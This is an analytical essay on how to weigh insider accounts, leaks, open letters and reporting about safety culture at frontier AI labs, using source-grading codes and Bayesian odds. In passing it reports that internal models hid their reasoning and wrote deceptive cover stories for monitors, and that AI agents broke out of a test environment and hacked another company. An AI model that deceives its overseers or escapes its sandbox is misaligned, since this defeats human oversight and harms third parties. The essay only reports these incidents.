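# Insider accounts, leaks and investigative reporting as evidence on the culture of AI labs

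## How inside information about AI labs reaches the public and how to weigh it

Insider accounts, leaked documents and investigative reporting supply most of what the public knows about how safety is treated inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which develops Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. By July 2026 xAI had taken the name SpaceXAI, which appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, but most accounts of its inner workings use the old name. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that the nonprofit publishes twice a year, covers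 these five companies, the French company Mistral and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

The institute's difficulties illustrate why inside information matters. Its staff relied mainly on what the companies had published, supplemented by a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies returned. They could not verify individual answers and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Because companies decide what to disclose, a grader often cannot tell a lab with poor practices from one that is merely secretive. Investigative journalism filled some of the gaps by revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. The institute also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

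Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats risk when safety causes delay or expense. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), by the same group, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organization and in its people, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The group admitted that such attitudes are intangible and proposed to judge them by their tangible effects. Several of the effects it listed apply to AI with little change, such as a safety policy that overrides production schedules if necessary, and enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure". The group also expected that if someone simply asked people in the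 industry about their safety culture, everybody would answer, "But this is what we do already".

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past technological disasters can teach AI developers, warns against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system. Culture determines which actions count as legitimate, such as whether a junior operator may overrule a senior one, or whether a person who expects a failure can refuse to go ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says auditors should check whether people in the organization look for hidden weaknesses before those cause incidents, as well as whether safety policies exist. A published policy reveals little about whether people can object or whether they look for weaknesses. Employees see the evidence in meetings, in launch decisions and in what happens to the person who objects.

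### The channels

An insider account is a statement about a lab by someone who works or worked there. Some insiders speak in their own names by signing an open letter or explaining a resignation. Others leak confidential documents. Employees also answer anonymous surveys and internal polls and rate their employers on review sites. Lawsuits and legislative hearings produce testimony under oath, and a court can compel a company to hand over emails that were not written for the public. Reporters interview people who do not want to be named, or visit a lab with its permission and on its terms. Academic researchers interview practitioners and usually withhold their names and employers. Researchers at one lab criticize another, and the companies respond to all of this with their own statements.

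Each channel selects information differently. People choose whether to sign a letter, lawyers pick the exhibits that help their side, and reporters choose which of many conversations become stories.

Anonymous disclosures have become far more common. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people at AI companies who want to flag risks. Its *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 anonymous cases tracked between March 2025 and February 2026 and classes 16 of them as AI safety concerns. By AIWI's count, that one year of anonymous disclosures exceeded all the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade. The number of insiders per case ranged from one to more than 30, and most of the 16 safety cases reached the public mainly through the press. Because AIWI chose which cases to include, the figures don't measure the total amount of dissent.

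Employees with concerns probably seldom go to the press first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* argues that many AI risks are visible only to people with internal access, and cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. Three-quarters of that program's award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organization. If employees of AI labs do the same, many public accounts were preceded by internal messages and meetings that could in principle confirm or refute them.

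### Events, judgements and forecasts

A single account often mixes an observed event, a judgement of the culture and a forecast about AI. Suppose an engineer, Ruth, leaves an AI lab after two years on its testing team. She tells a reporter that on 3 March a product manager cut the tests of a new model from six weeks to nine days. She adds that the leadership has stopped caring about safety, and that a model of this kind will escape human control before 2030.

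Ruth is about as good a witness as possible to the meeting on 3 March. She was there and heard the manager, the calendar would show the change of dates, and the other people in the room could contradict her.

Her statement about the leadership goes beyond what she saw. It rests on that meeting, on others like it, and on some standard of how much a company ought to care. A colleague on the security team who watched the same executives delay a launch in May could honestly disagree. Being at the meeting does little to support her forecast. She may have worked with unreleased models, which most forecasters haven't, and she can report what she saw them do. But getting from those observations to a prediction about 2030 depends on arguments that outsiders can examine as well as she can.

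Readers who don't separate Ruth's account of the meeting from her forecast can misjudge either one. They may mistake the forecast for inside knowledge because she is precise about the meeting, or dismiss her account of the meeting because the forecast seems far-fetched.

Real reports mix observations, judgments and predictions in the same way. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article on the news site Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Mills reported that researchers had seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Multiple employees judged that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. One researcher predicted that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

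Test logs could confirm or refute the observation about hidden reasoning, but not the prediction, and the insiders disagreed about what lay ahead. Some thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models, while others were unconvinced and wanted companies to stop training new ones. Inside access evidently does not settle the matter. In response to the judgement about the executives, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. That claim can be checked, and if it is accurate, it is some evidence against the fear that executives will always put profit first.

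Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the worry exists inside these companies, but not what share of the workforce holds it. People who talk to reporters may differ systematically from those who do not (selection bias).

### Testing a source

Weighing an insider account starts with how the speaker came to know something. Someone who attended a launch meeting has first-hand knowledge, while someone who heard about it from a colleague is passing on hearsay, and details can change with every retelling. Journalists' stock phrases blur this difference, because "familiar with the matter" can describe a participant or someone who read an email about it afterwards. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of the people who spoke to Axios worked outside the two companies.

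Insiders' jobs and dates of access limit what they could have seen. Large companies divide their work, so an engineer on one team may know nothing about another team's tests, and a researcher who left in 2023 could not have witnessed a decision in 2026. The number of sources can therefore mislead. One of the xAI cases in AIWI's collection rests on nearly 20 people, but they knew about DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which reportedly used Grok to scan the messages of federal workers. They can describe what a customer did with the product but can say very little about the culture of the lab that made it.

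Specific statements deserve more weight than vague ones because they are easier to refute. "The tests took nine days" could be proved false, whereas "safety took a back seat" is compatible with almost any set of facts. Detail isn't proof, since a liar can invent it. It counts most when someone who holds the records has had the chance to contradict it and has instead given a non-denial, a reply that sounds like a denial but doesn't dispute the specific claim.

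Nearly everyone who talks has a motive, whether resentment, loyalty, a financial stake, a wish for regulation or alarm. A motive doesn't make a statement false, but it is a reason for doubt if it would lead the person to say the same thing even if it were untrue. The sources for another of AIWI's cases, the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use, included senior Pentagon and administration officials. As parties to the dispute, they were well placed to describe what the Pentagon had demanded, but much less well placed to explain Anthropic's reasons for refusing.

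A statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker's own interests, is more credible because few people will lie to their own disadvantage. An employee who gives up valuable shares to criticize a company offers some evidence of sincerity, as does an executive who admits to a failure that nobody had noticed. Anonymous statements get less credibility from this because the speaker risks less, though some risk remains. According to a single unnamed source in one of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team fed news articles into a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to work out which employees could have leaked the contents. Willingness to accept harm is evidence only of sincerity, and a sincere person can still be wrong about what a test showed.

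Another test is whether the sources are independent, meaning that their knowledge does not come from one another or from a common origin. If eight employees all heard about a decision from the same manager, a reporter who interviews all eight still has only one independent source, and all eight will be wrong if the manager was mistaken.

The other test is whether an account matches documents, which can make the number of witnesses almost irrelevant. One case in AIWI's collection comes from a single anonymous Meta employee and concerns a 200-page internal policy that permitted chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. Thirty people's recollections of such a policy would have been weaker evidence that it existed. However, a policy document proves only what a company wrote down, not how employees applied it.

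### The Admiralty code

Some of these tests apply to the source and others to the particular piece of information, and intelligence services grade the two separately. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a grading code that NATO still uses in a modified form. The source gets a letter, based largely on past record, and the item gets a number, based largely on how well it fits with what other sources have supplied.

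| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The NATO standard, as reproduced by Dragos, requires analysts to rate a source's reliability (the letter) and the information's credibility (the number) "independently of each other". A trusted source can pass on something that contradicts everything else on file (A5), and a habitual liar can report something that others have confirmed (E1). In practice, people tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or B2, because their trust in a source affects how they judge its claims. The second grade then adds no information to the first.

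For sources on AI labs, the letter will very often be F, because it depends on a source's record and an employee who speaks out may do so only once in a career. An unnamed person in a news story is an F to the reader even if the reporter, who has relied on that person for years, would privately give a B. The reader can still grade the reporter and the outlet. Company spokespeople can also be graded, because their past statements are public and anyone can compare them with later events.

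Much of the assessment therefore depends on the number. The standard reserves 5 for items that contradict established information and 6 for new items that offer no basis for comparison. A first report about an unreleased model may well deserve an F6. This grade means that a careful reader should withhold judgment until there is something to compare the report with, not that the report is false.

### How far a report should change a belief

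The code sorts information but gives no rule for how much an item should change anyone's mind. Probability theory has such a rule, and it is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, one chance that the claim is true against three that it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

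The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain lab cut its safety tests short before a launch, and then reads a press report that it did. Many such decisions never become public, so suppose the probability of a report appearing is 0.3 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, a report might still appear through misunderstanding, exaggeration or malice, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.05, or 6. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 3 by 6 gives 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

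| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One report | 6 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One report, then an independent second | 6 × 6 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| One report, then one with some of the same sources | 6 × 1.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One report, then a repeat of it | 6 × 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| No report at all | 0.74 | about 1 to 4 | 20% |

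An independent second report multiplies the odds by 6 again. A news site that only repeats the first report barely changes them. It would have been about as likely to repeat the story if the story were false, so the ratio is close to 1. Reports that share some of their sources fall in between. The 1.5 in the table assumes that, once the first story is out, a second has a probability of 0.6 of appearing if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false.

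Silence is weak evidence against a claim. The probability of hearing nothing is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, a ratio of 0.74, which lowers a 25% probability that the claim is true only to about 20%. Silence is even weaker evidence when few reporters cover the lab. If the probability of a report is 0.03 when the claim is true and 0.005 when it is false, a report would still have a ratio of 6, but hearing nothing would lower the 25% only to 24.5%.

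All of these inputs are illustrative, and their real values are hard to estimate. The figure of 0.05 for a false report matters most and is the least certain. If it were 0.15, the ratio would drop to 2, and one report would raise the reader's estimate from 25% to only 40%. If it were 0.01, the same report would raise the estimate to 91%. Nobody can calculate the true figure because nobody has a count of false stories about AI labs, and a false story that nobody can check may never be exposed.

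The tests of a source in effect estimate these two probabilities. First-hand knowledge and a good fit with documents make a false report less likely. If a grudge would lead the source to make the same accusation whatever the facts, the ratio moves closer to 1. A statement against interest moves it further from 1, because hardly anyone would harm their own interests by saying something untrue.

Even a well-supported event may be only weak evidence about a lab's culture. Suppose the reader thinks the lab's safety culture is equally likely to be poor or sound, and that a lab with a poor culture is twice as likely to cut its tests short (one in three against one in six, which average to the 25% in the example). After two independent reports, the reader is 92% sure that the lab cut the tests short. Belief in a poor culture has risen only from 50% to about 65%, because labs with sound cultures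 sometimes shorten tests too, for example when better tools make the work faster.

### Reports about OpenAI's testing time

The worked example resembles a real case. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. According to AIWI's summary, the story was based on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing process, one of whom had tested the model o3. Testers said that under an earlier six-month schedule some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months, and that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. These claims are specific and come from people in a position to know.

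On 11 April a second headline appeared, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The article attributes the claim to the *Financial Times*, so it adds almost no independent evidence on this point. Anyone counting headlines that week would have mistaken one investigation for a growing body of evidence.

Better support came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and has tested several for OpenAI. In February 2025, METR published a first-hand statement, under its own name, that it had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a version saved partway through development, a week before the model's release. The statement predates the newspaper's story, so it cannot have been based on it, and both describe a short testing time and the use of an earlier version. METR made a similar comment about o3 and its smaller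 companion o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR describing its evaluation as "conducted in a relatively short time" and includes its comment that it expected more effort would have drawn higher performance from the model.

These statements are to some degree against METR's interest, because METR needs the cooperation of labs to do its work and a remark about haste weakens the authority of its own results. But any evaluator would like more time, which gives METR a reason to point out the shortage.

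AIWI records METR as having corroborated the newspaper's story, but METR can confirm only the access it had itself. A company could give an outside evaluator one week while its own staff tested for much longer. METR's account may also not be independent of the story, because the eight sources are unnamed and an outsider cannot rule out that one of them worked for an outside evaluator, perhaps METR itself. The second ratio should therefore be lower than 6, but not close to 1.

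More than a year later, some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The article covers the labs in general and a later generation of models, so it cannot confirm what OpenAI did in the spring of 2025, but it makes it less likely that the complaint was limited to one company or period. It also gives the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power as causes, which matter more for judging a lab's culture than for establishing what happened. A lab may be short of testing time because its leaders are indifferent to the results, or because computing power is scarce and a competitor is about to launch. Under the IAEA group's standard, the haste would count against the lab in either case, because management should give safety work the staff and money it needs.

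## Open letters and the question of which employees speak

Most employees of AI labs never speak publicly about how their employer treats safety, and the few who do are not a random sample. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 100 of whom are worried about its safety practices. Over a year, 5% of the worried employees speak out, and 0.1% of the other 900 publicly defend the company. The public hears from five worried employees and, on average, 0.9 unworried ones, so about 85% of those who speak are worried, compared with 10% of the staff.

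The distortion arises because a worried employee is 50 times as likely to speak as an unworried one. The odds that a random employee is worried are 1 to 9, so the odds that a random speaker is worried are 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. Anyone who knew how much more likely worried employees were to speak could use the share of speakers who are worried to estimate the share of all staff who are, but nobody knows this for any real lab. If worried employees were only five times as likely to speak, the same 85% would imply that about 53% of the staff were worried.

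In the example, 100 of the 1,000 people are worried, but only five speak out. Outsiders will overestimate the alarm if they judge by the insiders in the news, nearly all of whom are alarmed, and underestimate it if they judge by how few of the 1,000 have complained.

### What the letters recorded

An open letter has a fixed text and a list of signatories, so outsiders can see exactly what people agreed to and roughly how many agreed. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and all of those except Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, had already left the lab they were writing about. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous.

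The signatories asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public with confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies.

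Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found little substance in the charges. In the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organizers, made only one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Confidentiality agreements would explain the lack of detail, but so would having nothing more to report. The letter is therefore better evidence that employees felt unable to speak than of any particular safety failure.

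"We Will Not Be Divided", a letter from early 2026 about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, there were more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half had withheld their names, though all were verified current employees. Fortune (2026) later put the total at nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at almost a thousand.

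Google employs far more people than OpenAI, so its larger number of signatures doesn't show that concern was more common there. OpenAI's signatories also had some support from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who told employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to an internal memo that Engadget mentions.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is much larger and easier to analyze. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down now.

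The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day under the title *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total kept rising, and the programmer Willison records 1,324.

People seem more willing to give their names when a letter doesn't attack their employer. For comparison, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a protest to Amazon's chief executive about the company's approach to AI, in which none of the signatories was named.

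| Letter | Signatories | Unnamed | Relation to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | Critical of AI companies, including the signatories' own |
| Amazon employees, November 2025 | over 1,000 | all | Critical of the employer |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | over 450 (early count) | about half | Urged employers to resist the government |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 (first day) | 267 (24%) | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |

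Four letters are too few to prove the pattern. The Right to Warn figure understates it because it includes former employees, who have less to fear. Four of the five current employees who signed that letter did so anonymously.

### Signing rates and their weaknesses

A signature count is more useful as a share of the people who could have signed. Andrew Trask calculated this share for *Pacing the Frontier* on the evening of its release, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes his figures.

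| Company | Signing rate | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The rates are less precise than they look, because people write their own LinkedIn profiles, some forget to update them after leaving, and others have no profile. Google's rate is the hardest to interpret. Its denominator of 10,219 covers only a fraction of the company, but the signatories listed under Google include at least one person from its cloud business, so some of them may not belong to the group Trask counted. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for company names, which can count a person twice if the company's name appears twice in their entry. This error is probably small, since akrolsmir's totals for the same day are only slightly lower.

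Anthropic's rate would remain higher than OpenAI's even with large errors in the employee counts. The two rates would be equal only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. OpenAI's lead over Google is less certain, because Google's rate would be higher if the relevant part of the company had fewer than about 6,000 people.

Even exact signing rates would not measure how many employees agreed with the letter, because some may not have seen it on the first day and others may have agreed but disliked signing petitions. Mowshowitz notes that the organizers seem to have focused on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than the overall 4%. The timing may also have mattered, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its own AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company.

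xAI is almost absent. Mowshowitz calls it the only company conspicuously missing, and in akrolsmir's copy the four largest groups leave just 18 signatures for all other employers combined. That could mean that xAI's staff were less worried, that they feared the consequences of signing, or that few of them knew the organizers. The list can't distinguish between these explanations, and the third would also help to explain why reporters hear less from some labs than from others.

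### When the employer approves

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signs a text the boss has signed risks little at work and may even gain some goodwill, so the signature is not a statement against interest. An employee with no particular worries might also sign, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1 and makes the signature weaker evidence of worry.

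Even with approval, about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by the first evening, if the LinkedIn figure is roughly right. Signatures from Meta may also reveal more about the individual than those from Anthropic. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day the letter appeared that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", but Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, still signed.

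Critics quoted by the same outlet suspected the companies of bad faith. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the leaders who signed "could just stop", and others suspected large labs of trying to shut out competitors. Sinofsky overlooks the letter's argument that no company will slow down alone under competitive pressure. The suspicion about shutting out competitors is harder to dismiss, because employees who own shares in a lab would also profit from rules that kept rivals out, but nobody has shown that this motivated the people who signed.

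A signature is limited evidence of what an employee believes, because the letter let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or a slowdown now. Mowshowitz praises it for this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes that many lab employees are "terrified". Some clearly are. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added a comment describing a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But one version of the page had only 76 comments for 1,171 signatures, and the commenters were a self-selected subset of an already self-selected group.

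The letter is also mostly a forecast and a policy request. It attributes the pressure to move fast to competition and doesn't accuse any lab of neglecting safety. More than 1,000 signatures are good evidence that people at several labs, including senior scientists, are seriously concerned about automated AI research, but only weak evidence about any one lab's safety culture.

In November 2023, after the board removed Altman, a far larger share of OpenAI employees, the vast majority, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. As Platformer points out, the company's commercial prospects meant that their shares would be worth millions of dollars, so signing was in their financial interest. Refusing also becomes conspicuous once nearly everyone else has signed. And an employee who distrusted Altman on safety could still have signed to keep the company from collapsing.

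A near-unanimous letter can thus hide disagreement. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped remove Altman and then backed his return. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led a team with him that worked on controlling future AI systems. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety. The 2023 letter shows that employees wanted Altman and the company back, but it can't show how many were satisfied with its safety practices.

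### OpenAI's exit agreements

Very few other former employees said anything that month, and Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed.

Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they already owned. For many employees this equity was worth more than their salary, and it could be worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo left without signing and said he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum. Few statements by AI lab employees have been so clearly against the speaker's interest. His refusal to sign is strong evidence that he had sincerely lost confidence in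 OpenAI, but not that he was right to.

OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. Asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson did not deny it, answering, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI's statement may well have been true, but the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

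On 18 May Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He apologized and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published documents that made his denial harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the employees' equity. These papers allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares and to decide who could sell them.

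The documents also showed how the company had used the terms. In two cases it gave people seven days to sign. When one former employee asked for more time, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Another hired a lawyer and refused the first agreement. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling this person that anyone who didn't sign would be excluded from the share sales it organized. Because the company was private, staff could usually sell their shares only in those sales, so the former employee would have kept the shares but found them very hard to sell.

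The documents prove what the terms were and who signed them, but not what Altman knew, because a chief executive can sign incorporation papers without reading every clause. They do make it less likely that he was unaware of the clauses, and OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how they could have got there without his knowledge. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggest Altman did know, but its only evidence was Vox's. In a court declaration filed in April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov alleged that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was in a position to know what Altman had told the staff, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

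Kwon explained in an internal message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, some people at the company knew of the problem for weeks before the first article appeared. OpenAI announced the change only after that article. In a memo to former employees, which CNBC (2024) saw, the company promised not to cancel vested shares or enforce the non-disparagement terms. Its public statement made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

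Accounts differ on how many people this freed. CNBC describes the memo as addressed to each former employee, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a majority of them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* puts the number of people once bound in the hundreds and notes that few had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to a way around secret orders, in which a company publishes a statement that it has never received one and deletes the statement if it does. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticize OpenAI can say so, and readers can then wonder whether those who don't are still bound.

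If a contract prevents people from speaking whether or not they have something to report, their silence is almost no evidence of what they think. The lack of public criticism from former OpenAI employees before May 2024 was therefore little evidence that they were content. Right to Warn appeared less than two weeks after the release, and five former OpenAI employees signed it by name. They still had to keep confidential information secret, which may be why they criticized the company mostly in general terms.

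### Other labs and other employers

Less is known about Anthropic's terms. In 2024 someone publicly alleged that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticize it and never to reveal the promise. The accuser relied on private information and knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. McCandlish said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

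Anthropic's confirmation matters more than the allegation because it was against the company's interest. The number of people who signed is not public. The pressure to sign was probably weaker than at OpenAI, since a person who turns down severance pay loses an extra payment but keeps the shares they have already earned. Even so, if a former Anthropic employee took such a deal before mid-2024, their silence can't count as approval.

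Evidence from ordinary employers suggests that such contracts make the record too favorable to employers. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied employer reviews on the website Glassdoor after US states, including California, stopped companies from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. Reviews became more negative, which implies that the agreements had held back critics more than contented employees. The effect may differ in size at AI labs, where many of the practices that worry employees are legal.

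Newer laws protect some people who speak, mainly when they speak to the authorities. California's SB 53 covers employees of large AI developers who work on catastrophic risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting serious dangers or violations of the law to regulators or to certain people inside the company. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the Act. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. SB 53 does little for an engineer who signs an open letter or talks to a reporter. It could reduce public criticism if employees take their concerns to a regulator instead.

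Company policies have the same limitation. In mid-2025, AIWI found that OpenAI was the only one of six major AI companies to have published its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI has since updated it, after Anthropic took similar steps. A written policy helps only if employees trust it, and one insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

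### Which way the bias runs

Defenders of the labs can reasonably object that the insiders in the news are the most alarmed ones, as in the example of 1,000 employees. This objection assumes that worried employees speak more readily than their colleagues, but contracts and fear can make them speak less readily. Suppose a non-disparagement agreement cuts the share of worried employees who speak from 5% to 0.05%, while 0.1% of the others still praise the company. Worried employees then make up about 5% of the voices, half their share of the staff.

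Which force is stronger depends on the case. Before May 2024, OpenAI's contracts penalized former employees for criticizing the company but not for praising it, so the public record probably made OpenAI look better than its former staff thought it was. Right to Warn was skewed toward criticism, because alarmed people organized it and nobody asked the rest of the staff for their opinion. For *Pacing the Frontier*, leadership's approval probably raised the number of signatures at Anthropic and OpenAI, while employees at Meta had some reason not to sign.

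The balance can also shift within a single company. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers also warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Their colleagues may become more cautious even if the company's version is correct, because most of them can't check it. If fewer OpenAI employees criticize the company in the coming year, outsiders won't be able to tell from that alone whether its practices have improved or its staff have become more afraid.

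## Resignation statements and the motives of former employees

Someone who resigns from an AI lab no longer needs the company's approval and can explain in public why they left. People who resign usually sign their statements, so readers can look up their jobs and dates of employment and estimate how much they could have seen. Readers also know that the person has just made a sacrifice by leaving and has reasons to defend that decision.

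Former employees can have many interests, and not all of them favor criticism.

| Interest | How it tends to push an account |
|---|---|
| Grievance over a dismissal, a lost argument or a refused promotion | Harsher, especially about the managers involved |
| Self-justification | Harsher about the company at the time of leaving, gentler about the author's own years there |
| A new job at a rival | Harsher about the old employer, gentler about the new one |
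| Shares kept in the old employer | Gentler, since bad news could lower their value |
| Shares given up | No financial reason for restraint, but a reason to present the sacrifice as justified |
| A book, a campaign or a career as a commentator | More dramatic |
| Conviction about what AI will do | Toward whatever supports the cause |
| Loyalty to former colleagues | Gentler about the staff, sometimes harsher about executives |

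Most former employees have several of these interests at once, and outsiders know about only some of them. A new job soon becomes public, but the size of a shareholding rarely does. Conviction is the hardest to allow for because it can distort even an honest account. A person who sincerely expects a catastrophe will notice and remember the incidents that fit that expectation.

### Jacob Coxon's claims about OpenAI and Anthropic

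Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect any rival to be less careful. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

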